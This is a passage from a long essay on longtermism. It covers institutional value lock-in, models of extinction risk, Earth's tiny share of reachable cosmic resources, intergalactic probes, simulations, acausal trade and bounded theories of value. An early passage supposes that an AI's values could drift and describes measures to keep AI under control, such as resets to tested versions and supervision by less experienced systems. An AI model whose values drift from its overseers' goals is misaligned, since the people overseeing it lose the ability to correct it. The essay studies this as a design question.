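Their positive case starts with memory. An institution could store its goals as whole minds instead of written rules, and ask those minds about situations its founders never foresaw. Keeping several digital copies makes uncorrected errors extremely unlikely. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that most of them do is about 0.03%, and with eleven copies it is less than one in a billion. If the copies were kept in many places, some would also survive a local disaster.

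To keep acting on those goals, the institution then needs AI that shares them, but an AI's values might gradually change as it learns about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose often resetting systems to a version that has passed thorough tests, having less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones, and waking fresh copies of the original minds to judge hard cases. A very cautious institution could also ban the kinds of philosophy that might change its mind.

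Finally, the institution has to survive attack. If it began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could prevent anyone else from building a rival. The remaining threats would be meeting aliens, a universe-wide physical disaster, or the end of usable energy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could store its goals and resist attack, and less confident that AI values wouldn't drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim that lock-in is feasible but don't predict that anyone will choose it. They assume that someone has learned to make AI share an institution's goals and that a large majority of the world's powers have agreed to set the institution up.

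The case for stability over millions of years is strongest on Earth, because a civilisation there could achieve it by giving up growth, new technology and new ideas. That supports the idea that a bargain like Earthly Utopia could last. It gives less support to the idea that people could spread to other galaxies and keep using them well, because those people would have to keep learning without letting their values go wrong.

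Settling space could make some choices permanent even without a dominant institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as lock-in if independent groups set off in different directions and can never again coordinate. If settled star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them for good. Neighbouring stars in our galaxy are typically around five light-years apart. A fleet travelling at 10% of the speed of light would take 50 years to cross that distance, but light from its launch would arrive after five, giving the defenders about 45 years to prepare. They could use the whole energy output of their star to do so.

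But at 99% of the speed of light, the warning time falls to about 18 days, and nobody knows what weapons or shields such civilisations would have. A secure border also protects only the ownership of a star system. The inhabitants could still change their minds about how to use it, or destroy themselves.

### Effects that wash out

A commenter on MacAskill's post says that people who work on global health generally expect the effects of present choices to "wash out" long before the far future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future.

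Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, the difference it makes lasts until a "nullifying event" cancels it. A negative nullifying event destroys civilisation, so that the earlier rescue no longer matters. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, for example because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere. In simplified notation, the value of the second option is:

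EV = p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, and S is the yearly value of civilisation around each settled star. The number of settled stars at time t is n(t). Nullifying events occur at a yearly rate r, so e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by time t. The total is the sum over all future years until the last stars burn out.

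Tarsney mostly picks figures that are unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is two in a hundred trillion. He also assumes that Earth continues to produce 6 billion years of healthy life each year and that each settled star supports 300 million people. Settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads at 10% of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Exponential decay eventually overtakes this cubic growth, and how soon depends on r.

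| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average wait for one | Value if we settle space | Value if we stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The health programme is worth 1 in every row. With space settlement, the attempt to improve humanity's chances is worth more than that if the yearly rate is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. This Earth-bound threshold rises to 0.006 a year under more generous assumptions, in which a million dollars buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival and Earth becomes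 a hundred times as valuable.

Uncertainty about the true rate favours the longtermist option. Tarsney supposes a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one in a million or less. On these assumptions, the longtermist option is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use whole stars to power vast numbers of happy simulated minds raises this to about 160 billion times as much.

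Tarsney is uneasy about relying on this advantage because, on some reasonable views, nearly all of it could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a billion billion or less. Many people doubt that we should stake much on such tiny chances, however large the possible benefit. The problem is less serious for someone who thinks a million dollars can do much more for survival, and that settlement and long-term stability are more likely than not. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal. He also thinks it may make sense to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions, since at a rate of one event per 100,000 years, 99% of the value comes within about a million years.

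### A constant risk of extinction

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, thinks longtermists often overlook that a civilisation which survives one century must also survive the next. If extinction risk is a constant r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ, and the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. At 20% per century, close to some estimates of the present risk, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At 1% it can expect 99. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century.

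This limits what we can gain from safety now. Let L be the expected number of future centuries, so L = (1 − r) × (1 + L). If we removed all of this century's risk and left later risks alone, we could expect 1 + L centuries, a gain of exactly one century whatever r is. This assumes that every century is equally valuable, and the gain is larger if civilisation keeps growing.

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risks by 1%. Under their most favourable model, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 when Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme reduces the risk only in our own century. The best global health work costs about $100 per year of life saved.

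Thorstad also doubts that settlement would go as fast as Tarsney assumes. If settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, they advance at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The yearly rate at which Tarsney's longtermist option beats the health programme then falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145. There may also not be enough people to fill the planets. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, though he doesn't discuss digital minds.

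*Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes the assumption that extinction risk stays constant. It starts with the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that constant rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next century but less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which seems far too pessimistic.

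Part of the problem comes from treating an uncertain rate as known. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If we average the two rates, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.6%. But we should average the chances of survival instead. We have a 90% chance at the lower rate and almost none at the higher one, so the correct figure is about 45%. Each century we survive is also evidence for the lower rate.

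Some dangers also happen only once. Building superintelligence may be one, since people who survive the transition may not face the same danger every century. If the result is a benign singleton (a single agent that dominates the world), it might permanently remove other dangers too. The essay puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was just a subjective judgement.

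The exact number matters less than it seems to. Suppose civilisation has a 5% chance of becoming secure for a million centuries, and otherwise faces a 20% risk in each one. Its expected future is then about 50,000 centuries, nearly all of them from the secure case. The secure case would add less than the four centuries expected without it only if its probability were below about one in 250,000. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence that the risk will never fall. However, a singleton that permanently removes other dangers is itself a form of lock-in, so this reply depends on evidence that such an institution could last.

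### Where the value lies, and who can affect it

A high enough constant risk would refute Stein-Perlman's claim about where the value lies. We can estimate how high by extending Tarsney's formula to include the next thousand years on Earth and counting only extinctions as nullifying events. At a risk of 1% per century, more than 99.99% of the expected value lies beyond Earth. With Thorstad's slower settlement, the share falls to about three quarters. At 20% per century, even with fast settlement, only about a fifth lies beyond Earth, because humanity has an 11% chance of surviving until settlement begins.

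The best feasible future would also shrink. If futures differed only in how long they happened to survive, one at the 99.99th percentile would last about 4,100 years under the 20% risk. Its settlers would have reached fewer than 3,000 stars by then, a negligible share of the reachable matter.

Positive nullifying events, by contrast, reduce our influence on the total value without changing where that value lies. If another civilisation would settle the same galaxies after our extinction and use them just as well, our survival makes little difference to the total, but the value is still in those galaxies. Tarsney cites work in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so we can't say how much this reduces our influence. Our difficulty in predicting which actions will help also limits our influence, but it doesn't change where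 the value lies either.

Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later people can undo the changes or would have made them anyway. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think this could stop being true. But the choice between a great use and a mediocre one matters over billions of years only if both would last. If people who started with a mediocre use would correct it after ten thousand years, the loss would be limited to those ten thousand years, at most about one part in 100,000 of the total by Bostrom's figures.

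## How much matter can be reached, and what share of it is Earth's

Stein-Perlman argues that the fate of Earth hardly affects whether a future is great. The supporting arithmetic is similar to that of a farm with a hundred equal fields, where a field of average fertility grows 1% of the crop and one three times as fertile grows 3%. Earth is like one very small field in a farm that includes everything civilisation could ever reach.

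To do the sum, we divide the available resources into parcels, such as planets or stars, and measure them all in one unit, such as the energy they supply. If parcel i has rᵢ units of resources, and each unit does an amount of good vᵢ, the value of the future is:

V = Σ rᵢ × vᵢ

Let R be the total resources, so the average value per unit is V/R. Then:

Earth's share of value = (Earth's resources ÷ R) × (value per unit on Earth ÷ average value per unit)

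Earth can therefore have a large share of the value only if it has a large share of the resources or produces far more value than average per unit of resources.

Starlight offers a convenient way to estimate Earth's share of reachable resources. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* says the Sun produces two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars lie in the part of the universe we can affect. If we take 10²² and assume every star is as bright as the Sun, their total output is 2 × 10³¹ times the light Earth receives. Earth's share is about 5 parts in 10³². To create as much value as everyone else combined, people on Earth would have to get about 2 × 10³¹ times as much value from each unit of light.

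This overstates the total, since most stars are smaller and dimmer than the Sun. Ord estimates that all these stars emit 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light and that 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, so Earth's share is about 5 parts in 10³⁰. The advantage Earth would need falls to 2 × 10²⁹, which is a hundred times smaller but no more plausible.

We get a similar answer if we count matter instead of light. On Ord's figures, the affectable universe has a mass of about 10⁵³ kg, counting its energy as mass. About 69% of that is dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Of the rest, 98% is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg. Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kg, about one part in 10²⁶ of that.

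The same reasoning applies to time. A thousand years is one ten-millionth of the roughly ten-billion-year lifetime of a star like the Sun. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so a thousand years is at most a billionth of their lifetime. If we count only ten billion years of starlight at its present strength, the light that falls on Earth in the next thousand years is about one part in 2 × 10³⁶ of the total.

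### What the argument assumes

In Earthly Utopia, all the value is in the solar system because nobody uses anything else. This fits the formula, since leaving the rest of the universe unused lowers the average value per unit. The thesis is about how Earth compares with what the rest could have contributed. If everyone on Earth used its light perfectly and the rest went to waste, the future would reach 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the maximum, which is also how far it would fall short if Earth contributed nothing and the rest went perfectly. For events on Earth to lower the score by 0.1, each unit of light there would have to do 2 × 10²⁸ times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere.

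The conclusion needs five premises:

1. Value adds up across parcels of resources, as the formula assumes.
2. People, or machines acting for them, can reach most of this matter and put it to use.
3. A unit of resources far away can do roughly as much good as a unit on Earth.
4. No other civilisation would use the same matter just as well if we left it alone.
5. The universe is as large as it looks, and no comparable amount of value comes from anything other than the use of reachable matter.

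The word "roughly" in the third premise allows for large differences in value per unit of matter. If distant settlers got a millionth as much good from each unit as people on Earth, Earth would still have only about 5 parts in 10²⁴ of the value. Someone who says Earth is priceless is probably denying that value adds up at all, rather than claiming a very large multiple, and if value doesn't add up, these numbers don't matter.

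The fourth premise matters only to how much difference we make, as with the positive nullifying events in Tarsney's model.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is stretching. Ord compares them to marks on a stretched rubber band. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, and one about 14.4 billion light-years away recedes at the speed of light.

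To see how this limits travel, we can measure distances as they are today and let the scale factor a(t) describe how much the universe has stretched since. Light sent from Earth now covers one light-year of today's distances in its first year. By the time the universe has doubled in scale, light covers only half a light-year of them per year. The total distance it can ever cover is:

D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the unlimited future

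On the standard model of cosmology, the scale of the universe will eventually double every 12 billion years. If it did so from today, the integral over all future time would be 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's figure for the real universe is a little lower, at 16.5 billion, because the universe is currently growing faster, in percentage terms, than it eventually will. As Davis (2026) explains in *The Expanding Universe*, this is compatible with acceleration because each galaxy can recede faster and faster while the percentage rate falls.

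This limit is the cosmic event horizon. A signal we send today can never reach anything beyond it, and we will never see what is happening there today. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside. We can see much farther, out to 46.4 billion light-years, because light that left more distant galaxies long ago is reaching us now. We could therefore affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord and Davis both put the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, while *A Map of the Universe* puts it at 1.69.

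Ord points out that we can reach some galaxies that are already receding faster than light. The space between us and a light signal expands as the signal travels, which adds to the signal's speed away from us. The signal can therefore catch up with a galaxy that was receding faster than light when the signal left.

Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together even as the universe expands. The Milky Way belongs to a Local Group of about 55 galaxies, and in about 150 billion years those will be the only galaxies anyone here can reach. After that, settlers in different groups will be unable to help, correct or attack one another.

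All of this depends on dark energy staying constant, which is uncertain. Davis reports hints from measurements published in 2024 that it may vary over time. The effect of such variation would depend on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which the standard model sets at −1. Davis writes that an event horizon exists only if the expansion eventually becomes at least exponential. Ord's condition is weaker. He expects any w between −1 and −1/3 to leave only a finite number of galaxies in reach, because the expansion would still accelerate. The integral for the distance light can cover supports Ord's condition. If the universe's scale grew with the square of time, the growth would be slower than exponential, but that distance would still be finite.

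If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many galaxies we could reach, and Earth's share could be even smaller. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before travellers arrive, and they would eventually meet other civilisations. If w were below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in a "Big Rip". Davis thinks this unlikely because such a universe would be theoretically unstable. If a Big Rip happened soon enough, there might be no time to settle other galaxies, and a larger share of the value would be near Earth.

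### The cost of a late start

About three galaxies become permanently unreachable every year. This amounts to thousands of stars a second, but only about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, ten million years 0.2%, a hundred million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. His estimate for ten million years is about a fifth of the upper limit Bostrom gave in 2003.

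*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or claiming resources in space, so that nobody allocates them too early. During a fifty-year ban, the expansion of the universe would put only about one in a hundred million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Stars would also burn fuel in that time, but starlight may be a small part of the energy that a skilled civilisation could use.

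Travel takes far longer than deliberation. Ord calculates that, even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years, and reaching 99% of them would take 100 billion. Many of today's stars will have burned out by then, and a larger proportion of those left will be dim red dwarfs. The figure of 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts is therefore a rough ceiling, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than 10²⁰ to cast doubt on the conclusion about Earth.

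### Getting there

The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. A fleet that kept up 10% of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far as light, and so about a thousandth of the matter light could reach. At 90% of light speed it would reach 73% of that matter, and at 99% it would reach 97%. Ord notes that below about 2% of light speed, the amount would depend heavily on which galaxies are nearby. A fleet that couldn't exceed about 0.2% might never leave the Milky Way, because that is roughly the speed needed to escape its gravity from here.

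Slow travel makes surprisingly little difference to Earth's share. This table uses Ord's estimates of starlight and assumes that people could use all of it:

| What people can reach | Starlight available | How many times better Earth's use must be to match the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Other galaxies, at 10% of light speed | 4 × 10⁴³ watts | 2 × 10²⁶ |
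| Everything light can reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 2 × 10²⁹ |

Earth receives only one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. Even if nobody ever leaves the solar system, people could use much of the rest by building collectors in orbit around the Sun. If travel to other stars is impossible, the thesis still holds for Earth but not for the galaxies. The ban in Earthly Utopia would then be harmless, since it would rule out only resources that nobody could have used.

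In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the best-known case that travel between galaxies is possible. They would send each galaxy a small machine that could land on an asteroid, use its material to build copies of itself, and then build whatever else settlers needed. They set the machine's mass at 30 grams, partly by analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and contain everything needed to turn sunlight, air and soil into a tree that makes more acorns. Data storage isn't an obstacle, since they calculate that a gram of diamond could in theory hold roughly all the world's data along with digital copies of everyone in Britain.

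Stopping is much harder than storing data. The machine has to carry its own fuel for slowing down, and the fuel it will burn last adds to the weight it must slow down first. The relativistic rocket equation shows how quickly this adds up:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, m₀ is the mass before slowing down, m₁ is the mass that arrives, and u measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. For nuclear fission, u is about 4% of the speed of light. To stop from 50% of light speed, a fission probe must start slowing down with about a million times the mass that arrives, so delivering a 30-gram machine takes a probe of about 31 tonnes. For higher speeds, Armstrong and Sandberg choose better fuels. Stopping from 80% of light speed takes a probe of about 14 tonnes with fusion, and stopping from 99% takes one of about 3 kilograms with antimatter, the most speculative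 of the three fuels.

Launching is easier because the probe doesn't have to carry the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. They count 116 million galaxies within range at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Lowering the speed from 99% to 50% therefore divides the number of galaxies by about 36, whereas the cube rule gives a factor of about 8. One reason for the difference is that the cube rule is for a constant speed, but a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands.

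Getting a 35-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, and the Sun emits about 9 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. With perfect efficiency, that would launch about 150 probes to each of the 116 million galaxies. The energy claim is more sensitive to the size of the machine. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit, based on a cautious design from 1980. That is 17 million times the machine mass behind the six-hour figure, and would raise the energy needed to about 11,000 years of the Sun's whole output. The project would no longer be modest, but 11,000 years is short compared with the billions of years the journey takes. Settlers could also save energy by aiming for one galaxy in each cluster and spreading out from there.

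*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, a blog post by Beren (2026), describes a less optimistic design. Beren, who warns that he isn't a physicist, worries mainly about the journey. At 90% of the speed of light, hitting a one-gram clump of matter would destroy the probe. He would surround one tonne of payload with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment, including lasers to charge approaching dust and magnets to push it aside. The electronics would have to last for billions of years, repairing themselves with spare material. Aiming is also difficult, because we see a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as it was 10 billion years ago, and the probe would take about another 11 billion years to get there. Its builders would have to predict about 21 billion years of the galaxy's movement or let the probe steer.

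Beren expects so many failures that he would launch 100 or 1,000 probes at each galaxy. He thinks even trillions of launches would use only about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. If energy is that plentiful, the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build a machine that survives the journey, starts an industrial civilisation from rock, and still follows its original instructions. Beren doesn't address the last two problems. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task. They admit that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than estimating when, or whether, anyone could build it.

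Given the other premises, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of using all the reachable starlight has a hundred million times the expected value of certainly using all the Sun's. Anyone unwilling to rely on such tiny chances can use the percentile benchmark instead. That benchmark is based on futures in which the galaxies are settled, as long as the chance of settling them is above one in 10,000. Known physics and the examples of self-copying in nature seem to justify a probability at least that high.

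### From energy to lives

Energy is valuable for what it can support. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could host about 10¹⁶ people over the next billion years if its population stays near today's level. He also thinks civilisation could reach up to 10²⁰ stars, which might support about 10³⁵ biological human lives in total, or about 10⁵⁸ lives as digital minds.

The biological figure amounts to about 10¹⁵ lives per star, fewer than Earth alone would have, because most of each star's light would miss the settlers' homes, just as most sunlight misses Earth. Earth would therefore have one part in 10¹⁹ of the biological lives, far more than its share of the starlight. On the digital figure, it would have one part in 10⁴². Whether digital lives would count morally makes an enormous difference to how much good the universe could contain, but Earth's share is negligible either way.

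The comment about the Sun's energy comes from a discussion of wild animals, in which another commenter had suggested that humanity's survival might not be good if wild animals mostly live bad lives. The reply is that digital minds can live in many more places than animals can, so they could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. This share argument has the same limitation as the earlier one, because wild animals will be a tiny part of the future only if people create the digital minds.

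Starlight may also understate the energy available. Ord points out that less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever become light. Matter spiralling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. If civilisations could harness this, or something like it, the starlight they missed while travelling would be a minor loss.

For digital minds, temperature could matter even more than energy. A principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature:

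minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The background radiation of the universe is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 500 billion years its temperature will be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could run a trillion times as much computing. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature should settle at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy could then run about 3 × 10³⁰ times as much computing as today.

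On these figures, a patient civilisation would save its energy for over a trillion years and then think very slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill list using up resources quickly and inefficiently among the ways a future could lose most of its value. Ord presents the calculation only as an upper limit, because nobody knows whether a computer could work reliably at such temperatures. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the case for waiting. If waiting is worthwhile, the next thousand years have an even smaller share of the future's value. It would also change which resources matter, because one galaxy used late could support as much computing as a billion used while the universe is still relatively warm.

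### Other civilisations

The reachable matter may not be free for us to take. If launching probes to other galaxies is easy, civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, yet we see none. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper partly to sharpen this puzzle. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity* (2011) considers three explanations, each with different consequences for the argument about Earth's share.

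Intelligent life may be rare, perhaps because it seldom arises or because it soon destroys itself. In that case most of the matter is probably unclaimed, although frequent self-destruction would be a bad sign for our own survival. Another possibility is that rapid expansion is unsustainable, which would be evidence against our being able to reach distant galaxies and use them. A third is that other civilisations are already widespread but hidden from us, in which case the resources we are counting may already belong to them.

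An empty sky is also weaker evidence against expanding civilisations than it seems, especially against fast ones. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would be invisible to us until it was halfway to Earth. One spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we could see it.

Neighbours would reduce our share of the galaxies without making Earth important. If we could use only one galaxy in a million, we would still have about 20,000 of them, and Earth would receive about 5 parts in 10²⁴ of our starlight. Neighbours would have a greater effect on the difference our choices make. Suppose that without us, others would take a fraction q of the matter we would have settled, and would get k times as much good from each unit as we would. Our settlement then adds this fraction of the value we produce:

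difference = 1 − q × k

If others would take 90% of the matter and use it half as well, we add 55% of the value we produce. If they would take all of it, we add nothing if they would use it just as well as we do, and our expansion makes the universe worse if they would use it better. How well they would use it depends on whether they would value what is in fact worth valuing, and we have no evidence about that. Someone who thinks good values are special to humans will expect k to be low, while someone who thinks intelligent beings tend to discover moral truths will expect it to be close to one.

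Competition also increases how much we lose by waiting. Suppose our territory would eventually reach 100 million light-years in every direction before it met rivals, and everyone spreads at nearly the speed of light. Each year we wait moves the boundary half a light-year towards us, so we lose about one part in 67 million of the territory. That is about 75 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but it would still take 670,000 years of delay to lose 1%.

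Finding other life might also change what we want. Ord suggests that a civilisation that set out to fill a barren universe with life might turn to stewardship if it found simple life everywhere, or to conversation if it found other minds. These pursuits could be very good without using as much energy as possible to create lives.

### Simulations

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that we may be living in a simulation, and that future decision-makers may never take the idea seriously or may fail to make deals with whoever runs it. If we are, the distant galaxies may be little more than a backdrop. Whoever runs the simulation might also switch it off if our expansion required too much computing power.

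Being unsure whether the galaxies are real does little to increase Earth's share. If there is a 99% chance that we live in a small simulation and a 1% chance that the galaxies are real, the expected starlight falls by a factor of a hundred, which is tiny compared with 2 × 10²⁹.

The objection is stronger if there are many simulations. Suppose that for every real civilisation at our stage of history, there are N simulated copies that can't tell they are simulated. Suppose also that each copy lasts only long enough to contain as much value as Earth does in the share argument. If our copies make the same choices we do, those choices affect life on one real Earth, on N simulated Earths and in one real set of galaxies. The Earths would together contain as much value as the galaxies if N were about 2 × 10²⁹.

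Running 2 × 10²⁹ simulations would take all the reachable starlight if each used as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. Simulations might use much less than that, so we can't rule out that many. But for this version of the objection to hold, some civilisation must have acquired vast resources and chosen to use many of them to simulate people like us. We would then have a reason to care more about life on Earth, but most of the value would still depend on how someone used the matter in the galaxies.

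### Trading with people we can't contact

The event horizon limits what we can affect, but the universe continues beyond it. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that every possible history with a nonzero probability happens in infinitely many regions. If they are right, there are infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours, and infinitely many of every variation that physics allows.

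The formula has a problem if the universe already contains an infinite amount of good, because adding a galaxy of happy people doesn't make the total any larger. To keep using the share argument, we have to count only the value in the region we can affect and leave out the rest, which stays the same whatever we do.

Stein-Perlman allows that acausal trade may be an exception to his thesis, since it would mean that the rest doesn't stay the same. Imagine two civilisations that can never exchange a signal. One cares most about music and the other about wilderness, and each knows enough about how minds develop to predict that the other probably exists and reasons in a similar way. The music lovers set aside some planets as wilderness because they expect people who reason as they do to make the matching choice, and the wilderness lovers fund orchestras for the same reason. If each side can provide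 what the other wants while giving up little, both do better by their own standards, though neither ever learns that the trade took place.

For such a trade to work, each side has to treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, or as settled by the same reasoning. Many philosophers reject that, because nothing the music lovers do can cause an orchestra to exist beyond the horizon. Each side also has to predict accurately what strangers want. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if some theory recommending such trades is correct, never attempting them, or attempting them badly, is one of the errors that could make the future much less valuable.

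Even if the theory is right, it may not do much for Earthly Utopia. A civilisation needs planets, energy or computing to trade them, and one that never uses anything outside its solar system has very little to offer. Such trade would make reachable matter more valuable, because people could exchange it for what they want elsewhere. The theory would matter much for Earthly Utopia only if distant partners want something that doesn't depend on size, such as a promise never to torture anyone or respect for a particular moral rule. A civilisation confined to Earth could offer that as easily as one that had settled a billion galaxies.

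## Whether value grows in proportion to resources

Earth's share of the future's value is negligible in this calculation because the calculation assumes that a thousand flourishing galaxies are a thousand times better than one. Not everyone accepts that assumption, and Stein-Perlman's thesis fails if the first flourishing planet already achieves most of the possible good.

A linear view is a theory of value on which the most value attainable grows in proportion to the resources used. People usually arrive at one through separability, the idea that each region adds to the value of the world independently of what happens elsewhere. Suppose a flourishing galaxy adds one unit of value. If location makes no difference, an identical galaxy also adds one unit, whether or not the first exists, so a thousand of them add a thousand units.

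The total view is the simplest linear view, but there are others. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write the whole family as:

V = Σ f(w)

Here w is the wellbeing in one person's whole life, and the sum runs over everyone who ever lives. The total view sets f(w) = w. Critical-level views set f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c. Prioritarians choose an f that rises more slowly as w increases, because they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. On all of these views, doubling the number of people living equally well doubles the value, so someone who rejects the total view may still have to accept the thesis.

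Giving up separability has odd consequences. If the value of a new life depended on how everyone else had fared, discovering that the ancient Egyptians were miserable might give us a stronger reason to have children. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this kind of dependence on ancient societies or alien civilisations absurd. But some views that require rejecting separability don't seem confused. Someone who values variety may think that a second copy of the same galaxy adds little, and an egalitarian may care how people in one galaxy fare compared with people in another.

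Value might also not grow in proportion to resources for practical reasons, such as a bigger civilisation gaining more from specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these effects level out at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because someone who held such a view would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner.

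### Tiny chances of enormous value

The strongest complaint against linear views concerns common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion free and happy people live on a restored Earth and can choose among many cultures and communities. In this future, science and technology advance without endangering the world, people bargain instead of fighting, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

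Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of this future with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Common-sense utopia uses one star system out of about 10²², so on a linear view it scores roughly 10⁻²². The gamble scores about 10⁻⁵, which makes it 10¹⁷ times better. It would stay better until the chance of success fell to about one in 10²². (The score of 0.0001 in their earlier illustration was only a stand-in for a very small number. At that score, the guarantee would win.)

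Philosophers call this willingness to give up something excellent for a tiny chance of something vast "fanaticism". Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is something wrong with ranking the gamble so far above the guarantee, even if that ranking doesn't oblige anyone to take the gamble.

One fix is to ignore or discount very small probabilities. But many people would probably refuse the gamble even at 10%, so this fix would not satisfy them. They seem to doubt how much the extra galaxies are worth, and a limit on value addresses that doubt directly.

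A limit on value also solves the St Petersburg puzzle. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and awards 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, and it seems we should pay any price to play. If value cannot exceed some fixed amount, the game has a finite expected value and a reasonable price.

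### Putting a limit on value

On a bounded view, value cannot exceed a fixed limit. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the example is bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but levels off. A simple function of this kind is:

V = 1 − exp(−x/k)

Let x be the number of star systems that people use as well as they do in common-sense utopia, and let the constant k control how soon value levels off. If k is about 1.44, one star system is worth 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and each further system adds half of what remains. Two systems are worth 0.75, four 0.94, and ten 0.999. All the systems beyond the first four can add only about 0.06.

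On these numbers, common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and the 0.001% gamble scores 0.00001, so the guaranteed utopia is much better. Earthly Utopia would be about as good as common-sense utopia, a near-best future would need fewer than four star systems, and Stein-Perlman's thesis would be false.

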